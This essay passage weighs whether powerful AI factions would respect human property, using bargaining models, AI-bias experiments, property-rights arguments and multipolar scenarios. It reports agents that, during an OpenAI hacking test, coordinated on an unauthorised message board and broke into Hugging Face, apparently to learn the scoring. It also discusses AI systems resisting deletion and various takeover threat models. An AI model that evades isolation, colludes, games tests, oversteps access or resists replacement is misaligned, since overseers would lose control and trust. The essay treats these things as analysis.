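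Private information is one obstacle to agreement. Suppose North has discovered a flaw in South's defences. North would win a fight, so it wants more than half of whatever they are dividing. South, unaware of the flaw, offers half. North could prove its strength by describing the flaw, but South would then repair it.

The other is the *commitment problem*, which is that a bargain is hard to make when one side will later be strong enough to break it. Suppose South is building a data centre that will double its strength in two years. South can promise to respect today's division, but it will be able to break that promise once the data centre opens, so North has a reason to fight now.

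Perfect mind inspection would remove both obstacles if both sides allowed it, but each has a reason to refuse, because an inspector who can see whether a system is honest can probably see its plans and passwords too. An inspection also goes out of date as soon as the other side retrains its system. Tennenholtz's result also assumes that the program each side reads is the one that runs. In his setup, a shared computer runs both programs. North and South would need such a neutral machine, because otherwise either could show one program and run another.

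Assadi also doubts that AI systems could read one another very well. He describes neural networks as "opaque even to themselves", closer to brains than to formally verifiable software. The simple test of whether two programs match would work for two copies of one model but not for networks from different developers, which have no text in common. Theorists have since proposed programs that respond to what the other program would do, whatever its text, but a faction would still have to work that out for a rival network.

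In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan pointed out that AI is already easier to examine than people are. Developers can log everything a model learned from and look at each of its artificial neurons. Assadi agreed that researchers understand the inner workings of AI models better than those of human brains.

A system that couldn't read today's networks might also get around the problem by rebuilding itself in a form that others could read. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this sounds like a lot of trouble, but they think a guarantee that nobody will break a deal would be worth it. Nobody knows whether a rebuilt mind would stay as capable. Still, Assadi's point about opacity is based on how developers build AI now, and it has less force against systems that can design their own successors.

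He finds joint construction the most intriguing possibility. The parties to an agreement would together design an AI, called a "treaty bot", to enforce it. Assadi thinks one party might secretly build a back door into the bot, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it. This objection makes it less likely that all AI systems would join such an agreement, but it doesn't improve people's chances of joining, because they would be the least sophisticated party.

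He concludes that AI systems will probably coordinate better than people do without escaping these problems altogether.

Groups can, however, shut others out without fully trusting one another. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part.

### Whether people are too far behind to include

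Comparisons with hens and mice assume that people would have nothing useful to tell AI systems. Assadi borrows a reply from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who argues that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them. Ants that understood instructions could do valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. AI systems can already talk to people, so a lack of communication wouldn't prevent trade between them.

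Filan suspected that AI systems might develop a tool for coordinating that is as far beyond language as language is beyond anything ants have. He thought it would be a crazy coincidence if humans already had every important tool of this kind. His clearest example was accurately simulating somebody else. Assadi saw little use in another possibility, merging two minds into one, but he agreed about simulation. Before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations and see whether they defrauded him.

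He gave four answers to the general worry. First, there may be no further leap. Second, large differences in skill needn't matter between parties that grew up under the same system of property. Third, if only some AI systems made the leap, the others would have to fear losing out next. Fourth, people might improve themselves enough to take part.

Assadi illustrates the point about skill by comparing Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man may never understand Amazon's legal structures or its software, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock. But Amazon and the ice cream man are both subject to a state stronger than either of them, and the police would soon act against a company that robbed beach vendors. In the world that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, no state is stronger than the strongest AI factions. The ice cream man would be safe there only if the factions policed one another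 on his behalf.

### Where coalitions would draw the line

Even if AI factions could make binding deals, they wouldn't necessarily all end up on the same side. Assadi observes that the world divides naturally into camps in many ways, and that most of these divisions never lead to war. He asks why the line should run between AI systems and humans when mixed coalitions are possible. A data-centre operator might have more in common with the construction union whose members build its sites than with a rival operator's software.

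He thinks that denying legal rights to all AI systems could unite them around a shared grievance, and that a revolt might then treat all humans as the enemy. He cites slave revolts as precedents, including Haiti's, after which Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804.

Assadi also expects AI systems to be more likely to seize human property if a separate and extremely powerful society of them appeared suddenly. The closest historical case he finds is the colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century, where, on his account, Europeans met a people with far simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with. The Europeans killed many Tasmanians in a short war and removed the survivors. But he puts the chance of an explosive, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, and expects AI systems to spread gradually through organisations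 that also contain people. His argument is less reassuring if that chance is higher.

Mixed coalitions might also be temporary. Assadi allows that once humans are more fully obsolete, the coalitions could consist entirely of AI systems. People would then be left out of every coalition, although nobody had set out to exclude them as a group. Their protection would depend on whether AI systems have reason to leave human property alone, as Assadi separately argues they do.

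### Models that prefer machine-written text

Experiments on today's models can show whether AI systems already favour one another, though not what superior systems would agree to. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias*, using 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. One of the researchers, Jan Kulveit, also makes the competition argument in his work on gradual disempowerment.

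Each item already had a description written by a human. Five language models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba wrote new ones, working from a list of the product's features, the text of the paper, or the film's title and year. The same five models then acted as buyers or advisers and chose between the human and machine versions. They were shown each pair in both orders.

The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 89 percent of the time, while human judges did so 36 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78 percent against 61) and films (70 against 58). It disappeared for film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5, which the models chose 56 percent of the time and the humans 57 percent. Laurito and colleagues treat the human choices as a rough guide to real quality, so they count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds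 the humans'. That guide is weak because they had just 13 human judges, and they call this part of the study preliminary. The models are also several generations old.

Models that prefer machine-written text might each favor their own writing, or they might all favor the same kind of writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data to test which. He compared how often models chose their own text with how often they chose other models' text, adjusting for how appealing each model's writing was and how readily each model picked machine-written text.

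Across all three sets of items, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be chance. OpenAI's two models showed no sign of favouring each other, though one pair is too few to settle whether related models do. Żatuchin calculates that the experiment would almost certainly have detected an advantage of five points but could easily have missed one of three. By comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

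Familiarity may explain much of the pattern. Among the earlier studies that Żatuchin reviews, one found that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Others tested ten models and found that they could not consistently recognise their own writing. In the runs where Żatuchin could check, the order of the two texts, rather than their content, typically decided about 40 percent of the items.

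So the bias extends across developers, but it isn't evidence of a faction. The models didn't communicate or agree on anything, and they gained nothing from their choices.

The bias could still shut people out. Laurito and colleagues expect that if companies let AI assistants sort job applications or business proposals, people will need a good model to write theirs, which would work like an entry fee. In a more speculative scenario, AI-run businesses with exclusive access to the best models would gradually trade mostly with one another. The entry fee would divide people who write with AI from people who don't, which fits Assadi's mixed coalitions better than a contest between humans and machines.

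Hiring is an obvious place for AI systems to agree terms among themselves, since applicants use AI to polish their résumés and employers use it to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang studied whether models favour their own output when they read résumés. They report that two simple countermeasures substantially reduced the bias. An employer could adopt these without bargaining with anyone, which would be unlikely if the models were a faction defending its interests.

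### Agents that worked together during a test

In July 2026, AI agents acted together on a large scale, against the wishes of the company that ran them. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what happened, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

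About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

This incident is much closer to a faction than a shared taste in prose is. Hundreds of agents pursued a common aim for days and divided the work among themselves. But the aim came from the test they were taking, and there is no sign that they wanted to keep resources or bargain with anyone afterwards. All of them were OpenAI's agents, so the incident is weak evidence of whether they would make terms with agents from Google or Anthropic.

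The agents coordinated by writing ordinary messages, without needing to inspect one another's minds or build a treaty bot. If such messages are enough for hundreds of agents to work together, Assadi's doubts about more exotic methods are less reassuring than they first seem. But people can read a message board too, and investigators were able to reconstruct much of what the agents had done.

About 500 of the agents that communicated never joined the attack, for whatever reason. The report describes one agent that concluded another was probably uploading malicious data to Hugging Face and decided not to get involved.

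## The view that AI systems have reason to uphold human law and property

People left out of AI factions' agreements could still be safe if the factions continued to respect human property. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared life among vastly more capable robots to retirement in a foreign country. A retiree, who has few skills to sell, wants low prices, some agreeable neighbours and a place where nobody will steal her savings. She doesn't research the inhabitants' moral opinions before deciding where to live.

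Hanson thought people should care most about sharing a workable law with future robots. If the robots used the same law with people as among themselves, he expected people's savings to buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world. He was arguing with most of his law and economics students, who wanted robots to be stupid, short-lived and easy to kill, and with two dozen experts at a workshop, who were happier with powerful robots but mostly thought it very important that the robots have the right values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson added that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with those who look, talk and act differently.

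Hanson's argument depends heavily on humans and robots sharing the same law. In the city of mice that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, the human residents have a law that doesn't cover the mice. Hanson's retiree can also move again if her new neighbours turn on her, while people living among robots might have nowhere else to go. One reader replied to Hanson that a good law would have to stop anyone from centralising power. His essay gives people a reason to want a shared law, but it doesn't explain why robots that could safely ignore the law would obey it.

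### Why both sides might attack under today's law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) try to give AI systems a reason to uphold human law and property. They want governments to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can.

The argument concerns AI systems of moderate power that want things their owners don't. They have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a fight. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may delete it. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less to the company than one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so the company has a strong reason to replace the first with the second. A system that can plan will expect to be replaced and so has a reason to resist. It will also expect the police, and perhaps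 the army, to side with the owner.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", who can each attack or leave the other alone. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. These are the payoffs from the truce between North and South multiplied by a thousand, so here too both sides attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

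Only the order of the payoffs matters. That order reflects the assumptions that a winner can seize what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that striking beats waiting to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation. In some of these, each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same, which would make peace easier to reach than they suppose.

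Threats of punishment can't fix this game, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. Suppose such a right leaves AIs with 1,500 and humans with 3,500 when humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey. The AIs prefer this to a war worth 1,000 to them, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But the arrangement works only because there is 5,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 in total, no division would give AIs more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000.

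People also give something up every time they honour a right of this kind, so an AI system would expect them to withdraw it eventually. The peace would depend on continued exploitation, because the AIs could gain by attacking if people became kinder and left them alone.

### How small trades change the payoffs

A promise not to attack would be useless as a contract, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep such a bargain. If one side cheats, the other can sue, and the cheat ends up with only 2.

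A gain of 3 looks poor beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again tomorrow and an attacker can win only once. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. If both expect trade to go on indefinitely, the game looks like this:

| | Humans trade | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs trade** | Each gets more than 5,000 | AIs 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AIs attack** | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | Each gets 1,000 |

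Neither side now gains by attacking a partner that intends to trade. Contracts work, unlike the right not to be deleted, because each trade makes both sides richer, so neither has to act against its own interests to keep its word.

In the sum of 5,001, a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general only raise the number of trades needed, but this holds only if the discount is tiny. Once each trade counts for 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth no more than 5,000. If both sides discount at 5 percent a year and trade every day, the series is worth about 22,000 and peace is the better choice, but if they make the same trades once a month, it is worth about 740 and attacking is better. The outcome therefore depends on how much trade yields in a year compared with what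 an attacker could seize, and the model includes no estimate of either.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets nothing by trying to trade and 1,000 by fighting. If it thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or trade, it should choose trade only if lasting peace would be worth more than 6,000. Salib and Goldstein think law helps most with this problem, since a public grant of rights would show AI systems that people intended to trade and understood why trade would benefit them. That seems right but incomplete, because a grant of rights is also a promise that has to survive later changes in power.

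Proponents of this view cite evidence from human societies for a link between trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other see less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but in both cases each group needed at least some of what the other had to sell.

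War destroys resources, which gives the stronger side another reason to compromise. In Salib and Goldstein's illustration, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If instead the AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 percent of resources, they could expect about 93 percent from fighting, and people about 5. Peace would still be better for both, but people could hold out for at most about 7 percent.

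Rights could also make AI systems more dangerous, since a system that earns money can buy weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, and they point out that fines can deter an AI system only once it has something to lose. They would also deny AI systems any general right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. They leave open whether AI systems should vote, noting that foreign companies can enforce contracts in countries where they have no say in elections.

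None of this would restrain a system so strong that it could win with almost no losses and had no use for people. Salib and Goldstein think only a very powerful system would fit that description, because even one that did everything better than people could still gain from hiring them. Their whole case for long-run peace depends on this claim.

### The worker who costs more than she makes

Proponents of this view defend it with comparative advantage, a principle that Duvenaud accepts but thinks too weak to keep people in work. Alice, a tax lawyer, bills $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take her half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires Betty. An AI system might likewise hire people to maintain its servers because its own time would be worth much more spent on other work.

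But Betty's fee also has to cover her rent. A worker might produce goods worth 1 a day while living on a plot of land whose space and energy would yield 5 a day if an AI system used them. She should still do whatever work she is least bad at, and anyone who needs that work done might gain by hiring her. But an AI firm would pay up to 5 a day for the plot, and she can't pay more than 1, so if she rents, she loses her home. Comparative advantage determines the best use of a worker who is already there, but it doesn't guarantee her a wage she can live on.

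The example also shows what a stronger party would gain by force. An AI faction that took the plot would get 5 a day and lose its trade with her, which can't be worth more than the 1 she produces, so it would gain at least 4 overall. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem, writing that if AI systems are short of energy, they will want to seize the world's power supply and leave people to "starve in the dark".

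She would be better off if AI systems were short of something people don't need, such as advanced chips. With no spare chips to run there, AI systems might get only 0.2 a day from using her plot. Her work would then be worth more than her upkeep, and nobody would gain by evicting her. Salib and Goldstein suggest that more powerful systems would tend to remove energy shortages, perhaps by building fusion reactors. But then the systems would want more chips, and chip factories need land and a lot of power.

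The worker is much safer if she owns the plot. She can refuse the offer of 5 and live there on her earnings of 1, even though this may be economically inefficient. If she owns two plots, she can live on one and rent out the other for nearly 5 a day, more than she could earn by working. People in Hanson's retirement country would also live on what they own. Secure ownership can protect someone whose labour is worth less than her upkeep, but only if the neighbouring AI faction has a reason to leave the plots alone. By assumption, her work isn't valuable enough to be that reason.

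### Why taking human property might frighten other owners

Assadi argues that AI systems have reason to respect human property even if they don't want anything people make. He treats secure property as a *focal point*, a rule that many parties follow because each expects the others to follow it. If a group of AI systems robbed people, every other owner would wonder whether they were next. Investment would fall, and the robbers might have less to buy with what they had taken.

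Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that Texans and Ohioans would stop trusting their own title deeds. He applies this argument even to the AI safety literature's stock example of a bad goal, a system whose only goal is to fill the world with paperclips. If it couldn't win alone, it might do better to get a job and buy paperclips with its wages.

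Suppose the faction next to the worker's plot owns property that yields 1,000 a day, and taking her plot would bring it another 4. If the theft added more than about 0.4 percentage points to the chance that others would take everything the faction owned, its expected loss would exceed its gain, so a modest loss of trust would be enough to protect her.

But if the faction could take a thousand such plots at once, it would gain 4,000 a day, and the bet would be worth making unless the added risk exceeded 80 percent. A bigger robbery would surely frighten other owners more, though perhaps not 200 times more. So the argument is strongest when people own little compared with AI systems. It would be weakest early on, when people still owned nearly everything, though AI systems might not yet be strong enough then to take it.

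Assadi also thinks AI systems will care about other people's property only if they have property of their own. A system without wages or legal standing has no reason to defend the legal order. If AI systems were paid wages, a company could recover the cost of training a system only if the system chose to repay it, so companies would have a commercial reason to build systems that wanted to repay it. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the systems' goals as given.

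Copying could undermine this plan. If anyone could copy a capable system at will, the copies would compete for the same jobs until their pay barely covered chips and electricity. They would then own very little and have little to lose from disorder. Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, which would help if the systems' human owners also limited how much they copied them.

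### Other rules the stronger parties could choose

Owners could feel secure under a rule that excluded people, as long as they were sure it would never exclude them. Assadi considers three such rules.

In one scenario, a single superintelligent system owns everything. It has no other owners to reassure, so the argument from trust doesn't apply. Assadi thinks this would require AI software to improve itself explosively. Whether that happens depends on how many times the software's efficiency doubles each time researchers double their total past effort. Progress speeds up if the number is above one and slows down if it is below. From noisy data, he estimates about a 50% chance that the number has recently been above one. His estimate for the explosion itself is much lower, because nobody would have time during one to build many more chips or collect much new data from the world.

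He expects gradual progress instead, because AI systems' skills are so uneven. A person who can solve olympiad problems can usually also book a flight, but the best models of early 2026 were far better at the mathematics than at booking flights. Such systems would have to work alongside people for years, acquiring property under human law as they did. By the time they no longer needed human labour, they would depend on a legal system that also protected human owners' property. The argument relies on this sequence, because AI systems that could do without people before they owned anything would have no property of their own for the law to protect.

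A rule that only exceptionally good coordinators may own property would be hard to apply if AI develops gradually. AI systems would vary in how well they coordinate, and those just above the threshold would worry that someone might raise it.

A rule that only AI systems may own property is more dangerous because everyone would know which side of it they were on. Assadi's points about shared grievances and mixed coalitions are reasons to think AI systems might not choose this rule, but they don't show that it would be unstable if they did, since no AI system would have to fear becoming human.

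### Seizures that spread fear and seizures that did not

Assadi's main evidence that attacks on property ruin economies is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to abolish private trade. Their 1919 programme promised steps towards abolishing money. The economy collapsed, and within a few years Lenin had retreated from these policies. Some of the damage, however, came from the First World War and the civil war. The Bolsheviks were also robbing the people who did the work, and a peasant who expects to lose his grain will plant less. But if machines ran the companies and people only held shares, the machines could keep working whoever owned the shares.

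Japan's land reform is closer to that case. After the Second World War, under American occupation, the government forced landlords to sell about a third of the country's farmland, mostly to their tenants, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. From the mid-1950s the economy grew extremely fast for almost two decades. Investors evidently didn't conclude that a government that had taken property from people who lived on rent would take everyone else's too.

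Assadi uses the removal of the Cherokees to argue that expropriation can be a mistake even for the stronger side. Thomas Jefferson had hoped that Native Americans would give up hunting for modern farming and then need much less land, so the United States could acquire the rest without harming them. The Cherokees largely adapted. Andrew Jackson's administration nevertheless stripped them of land that treaties guaranteed and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers out. He argues that the decision badly hurt Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the Indian Wars got worse.

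The removal may well have been costly in that way, but it didn't make white landowners doubt their title to their own land. They bought and sold the Cherokees' land under the same property law as before, and didn't expect to be dispossessed themselves. The Supreme Court had even sided with the Cherokees against Georgia in 1832. This is probably the most troubling case for Assadi's theory, since the Cherokees had treaties, farms and a good legal argument, and the stronger party still took their land without frightening its own members.

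Assadi himself considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which it was in the stronger side's interest to take everything. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, so its people had no law or trade in common with the colonists. Elsewhere, conquerors usually took less. Neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors seized all the property of the peoples they defeated, and some Indian princes kept their estates under British rule. Assadi's lesson, that gradual integration makes people safer, is sensible, but the Cherokees had spent decades adapting to the society that removed them.

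People would be better protected if their property were hard to separate from everyone else's. If AI factions and people held shares in the same companies through the same funds, a faction couldn't wipe out the human holdings without changing the rules its own shares depended on. Owners of a separate class of "human assets" would be closer to the position of Japan's landlords.

### Taxpayers, pensioners and who writes the law

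Besides secure property, people who owned nothing would need a state able to tax AI systems and share out the money. Some supporters of integrating AI systems into human law think this is more plausible than it sounds, because workers already support many old people they have never met. Most pay their taxes because becoming an outlaw, or leaving a country where business is good, would be worse, rather than out of love for the elderly. Workers might leave if the tax rate were 99 percent, so people would likewise have to keep their demands on AI systems moderate.

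Supporters add that people would start with an advantage, since they own the chips, factories and power contracts that the first highly capable systems would need. An AI business that tried to build its own civilisation in the desert would grow more slowly than one that leased a car factory. A country could waste this advantage by making AI so hard to use that the growth happened elsewhere, under a government that took little tax and did little monitoring. Supporters also observe that old institutions can govern things their founders did not foresee, as the American legal system of the 1780s now governs Apple.

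The comparison with pensioners leaves out much of what protects them. Pensioners vote in large numbers. Most of the taxpayers who support them have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems will not become human. A state that got its revenue and staff from AI systems would also need its citizens less, as Duvenaud argues. Critics of the pensioner argument find it hard to name a group that lost its economic role and kept its political power for long.

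AI taxpayers could also sue, lobby and finance campaigns, as rich taxpayers do now, rather than simply pay or flee. They might ask a court why the state should support one group of people more generously than another, or persuade a legislature to trim the payments slightly each year. Every step could be lawful. Assadi's argument gives AI systems a reason to keep property secure, but existing owners can be secure under very low taxes and under laws that no human wrote.

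### What became of Europe's landowners

European aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution in much the same position as people would have at the start of an AI economy. They owned most of the land, which was most of the capital, and in many countries they dominated politics. Canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment, and few others had as much money to put in. Yet within a century or two the aristocracy had become a minor force in nearly every industrial country. Revolutionaries seized their estates in some places, but aristocrats also declined in places where no one seized their estates.

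One problem was that the best investments were new. A landowner who put money into every established business of 1780 would have missed most of the growth of the next fifty years, which came from firms that didn't exist yet. Index funds have the same weakness today, since they track large listed companies and generally can't buy a start-up in its first month.

Landowners also knew less than the people who used their land. A landlord knew what a field produced, so he could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything beyond what the farmer needed to live on. He did not know what a cotton mill would earn on the same land, so the mill owner kept most of the gain and invested it in another mill. Human investors might know still less about companies that AI systems founded and ran. They would own the shares, but the AI managers would understand the business and make the decisions.

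Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose people start with all the world's capital, and in each economic generation newcomers take a tenth of whatever share people have left. After seven generations, people own less than half. If the economy also triples in each generation, people are by then about a thousand times richer, so hardly anyone would feel poor despite the large loss of relative power.

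This would happen only if AI systems earned and kept their own money. If competition between copies held their wages down to the cost of electricity, they would accumulate capital slowly or not at all, and human owners would keep much more of the gains. The case is also weaker if the managers are aligned AI systems working for the shareholders. But Assadi, Salib and Goldstein recommend contracts, property and wages for AI systems. The more these rights gave AI systems a stake in the law, the faster the human share of the economy might shrink.

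### What secure property would let people decide

Many aristocratic families are still very rich, but their political institutions fared worse. Britain's House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911. It still debates and votes on bills and can delay them, but a determined House of Commons can override it.

The electricity authority could end up in a similar position. Suppose the city's households hold a permanent legal title to 600 megawatts, and every AI faction in the region respects it because each wants others to respect its own titles. The board wouldn't need anyone's approval to keep the homes warm. It could sell 50 megawatts in the summer and build a library, or refuse to sell at any price. These would be real choices, and the AI factions would respect them. But the board would have no say over the 9,000 megawatts that AI firms had built for themselves, or over what those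 firms did to the river they used for cooling.

Success on these terms would therefore leave people comfortable and in control of whatever they owned. This would be much better than the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But people's agency would still be conditional, because their property titles would hold only while the factions found it useful to uphold them, and people would have little influence over when that changed.

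### Whether a peaceful loss of control would be bad

Some people who expect this future don't regard it as a disaster. They distinguish a violent loss of control, in which AI systems kill people or take their property, from a peaceful one, in which the human share of wealth and power shrinks while people live well. Many aristocrats were better off under industrialization than they would have been as lords of a poor country. On this view, their descendants, who have antibiotics and cheap flights, have little reason to complain.

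The moral argument goes further by comparing AI systems to children. Parents let their children grow up, make their own decisions and eventually run the world, though the children don't share all their parents' values and don't exist to serve them. If an AI system had a mind as rich as a person's, with its own plans and preferences, it isn't obvious why being made of silicon should disqualify it from the same freedom. We would be horrified if anyone proposed to breed human beings who could want only what their owners wanted.

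The comparison counts against treating permanent human control as good whatever the cost to others. But it depends on what AI systems experience and want, if anything. Salib and Goldstein point out that scientists have several competing theories of consciousness, and that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is what matters. If the systems had no experiences and wanted nothing of value, people would have given up their future for very little. Parents also have a fair idea of how children turn out because they were once children themselves, and people have no similar experience to help them predict how AI systems will turn out.

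Critics add that anyone can make a takeover acceptable by deciding to value whoever wins. Supporters can fairly answer that they care about the kind of mind that takes over, and that some winners would be worse than others. But that gives them good reason to want people to stay in charge until someone can tell which winners would be worse, since people could still hand over control later but probably couldn't take it back.

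## The view that people can gain from rivalry between AI factions

Shared law would protect people only while AI factions had their own reasons to keep it. Rivalry between the factions could give people bargaining power. A faction slightly too weak to beat its rival would benefit from any ally whose help would let it win, and it may have to offer that ally something in return.

The electricity authority's board gave way to the grid's operators because nobody else could run the grid. Suppose a second group of firms, with AI systems about as good as the first group's, wants to move into the city. Both groups want the same site on the river, and the board decides who may build there. Either group would much rather promise the homes 600 megawatts on the coldest evenings than lose the site, so the board can probably get that promise. The board still can't check the planning software itself, but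 it can pay each group to look for mistakes in the other's plans.

A reader's comment on *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay about projects the Foresight Institute would like to fund, applies the same idea to war. People might be unable to control or defeat either of two superhuman AI systems, but by taking a side they might still decide which one wins. This would require two such systems, with neither far ahead of the other.

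### One dominant AI or many

The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls a world ruled by one system "AI monotheism" and a world of many competing systems "AI polytheism". He used the terms in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), and has written about what would lead to each.

The size of a leading AI system's advantage depends on how its head start compares with the time systems take to double their abilities. A three-month lead puts a system 19 percent ahead if it and its rival both double every year, but makes it eight times as capable if they double every month. Millidge thinks early writers on AI expected doublings within seconds or hours because they imagined a mind that thought at the speed of a computer chip. Today's systems are far slower, and training a successor takes three to six months. A leader a few months ahead might therefore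 finish only a round or two of self-improvement before its rivals started theirs.

The leader also pulls away only if each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Millidge suspects that returns diminish, partly because developers already have to multiply their computing power for each further small drop in a model's errors. He counts the long exponential improvement of computer chips as evidence against this. Assadi's data on a similar question were noisy and supported both answers about equally.

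An AI with a big lead in intelligence would still have to defeat its rivals before they caught up. The fastest method would probably be a cyberattack that deleted rival systems or planted subtle faults in their training. Millidge thinks defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, but suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at breaking in. Slower methods, such as winning elections or buying up the world's chips, would probably take longer than the lead lasted.

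Millidge's last consideration is coalitions. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually keeps growing until victory is certain. Human opponents see this coming and combine against the leader. An AI system might likewise be "more powerful than anybody" without being "more powerful than everybody", and Millidge expects coalition politics in that situation. He observes that alliances in these games tend to settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength, permanently at war. A small third party would be in an excellent position to bargain with the two blocs, though living amid their war might be bad.

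Millidge leans towards having many AI systems, at least for a while, but says it would be foolhardy to be confident. He thinks the balance might not last, because AI systems that can copy themselves and share thoughts directly might merge into ever larger minds. If only one were left, he doesn't think there would be a way back. Even a 2 percent yearly risk of that outcome would reduce the chance that many systems still existed to about half after 35 years.

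The race looks close for now, at least judging by which models people use. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Usage is only a rough measure of power, because low prices explain part of the Chinese models' popularity and a company might keep its best system for its own research.

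### Whether competing AI systems would treat people well

A world of many AI systems could still be bad for people. Millidge warns that competition may select against systems that spend resources on humans. An AI system that uses part of its income to help people has less left for chips and copies of itself than a rival that doesn't. After enough rounds, most surviving systems would resemble the rival, even if developers had aligned every system at the start. Nobody has measured how much helping people would slow an AI system's growth, or how much keeping human managers would slow a firm's.

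Millidge's talk is more hopeful. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, but no single species has replaced all the others. When one species spreads, the rest do better by evolving to counter it, which reduces its advantage. He thinks human kindness and fairness also came from competition, because groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who don't. AI systems might arrive at similar values for the same reason.

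Millidge's conditions for this include roughly equal power, repeated dealings, a memory of who cheated, and gains from working together. People would meet few of these conditions in their dealings with superior AI systems. An AI society could therefore develop trust and a sense of fair play that covered only its own members, like the law among the humans in the city of mice. Millidge pictures people "sitting on the sidelines" because speech is so slow. He hopes that devices connecting brains to computers could bring them in, but admits that he doesn't have good answers.

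A stronger argument for having many AI systems is that a single system might be worse. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that a single organisation in control of advanced AI could fix its own values permanently and would attract ruthless people to its top jobs. An accident or a successful deception there would affect everyone. Rival powers that expected one organisation to take control might also attack first. The essay also describes the dangers of having many systems, including more people able to make biological weapons and repeated attempts to seize power. It doesn't weigh these dangers against those of a single system, and nobody has a good way to do so.

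Human institutions such as parliaments and city boards might be able to affect who rules while several AI systems are still competing, even if all of those systems are indifferent to people, but they can't once one system has won.

### How a small party can decide who wins

Suppose two AI factions each hold 48 percent of the power in a region, people hold the remaining 4 percent, and any group with more than half gets its way. These shares are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured real ones. The two factions together have 96 percent, and either faction together with the people has 52 percent. Any two of the three parties can therefore win, and the people's small share makes no difference.

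The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, expresses this as a number. He and the economist Martin Shubik applied it to voting three years later. To calculate it, we list every order in which the parties could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, exactly one party is *pivotal*, meaning that it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining. A party's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it is pivotal.

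Three parties can arrive in six orders. The first never has more than half the power, and the second always brings the total above half, so the second is pivotal. People come second in two of the six orders, so their value is one third, the same as that of a faction with twelve times their power.

Other divisions give very different results:

| Shares of power, in percent | Who can win | People's Shapley value |
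|---|---|---|
| Factions 48 and 48, people 4 | Any two parties | 1/3 |
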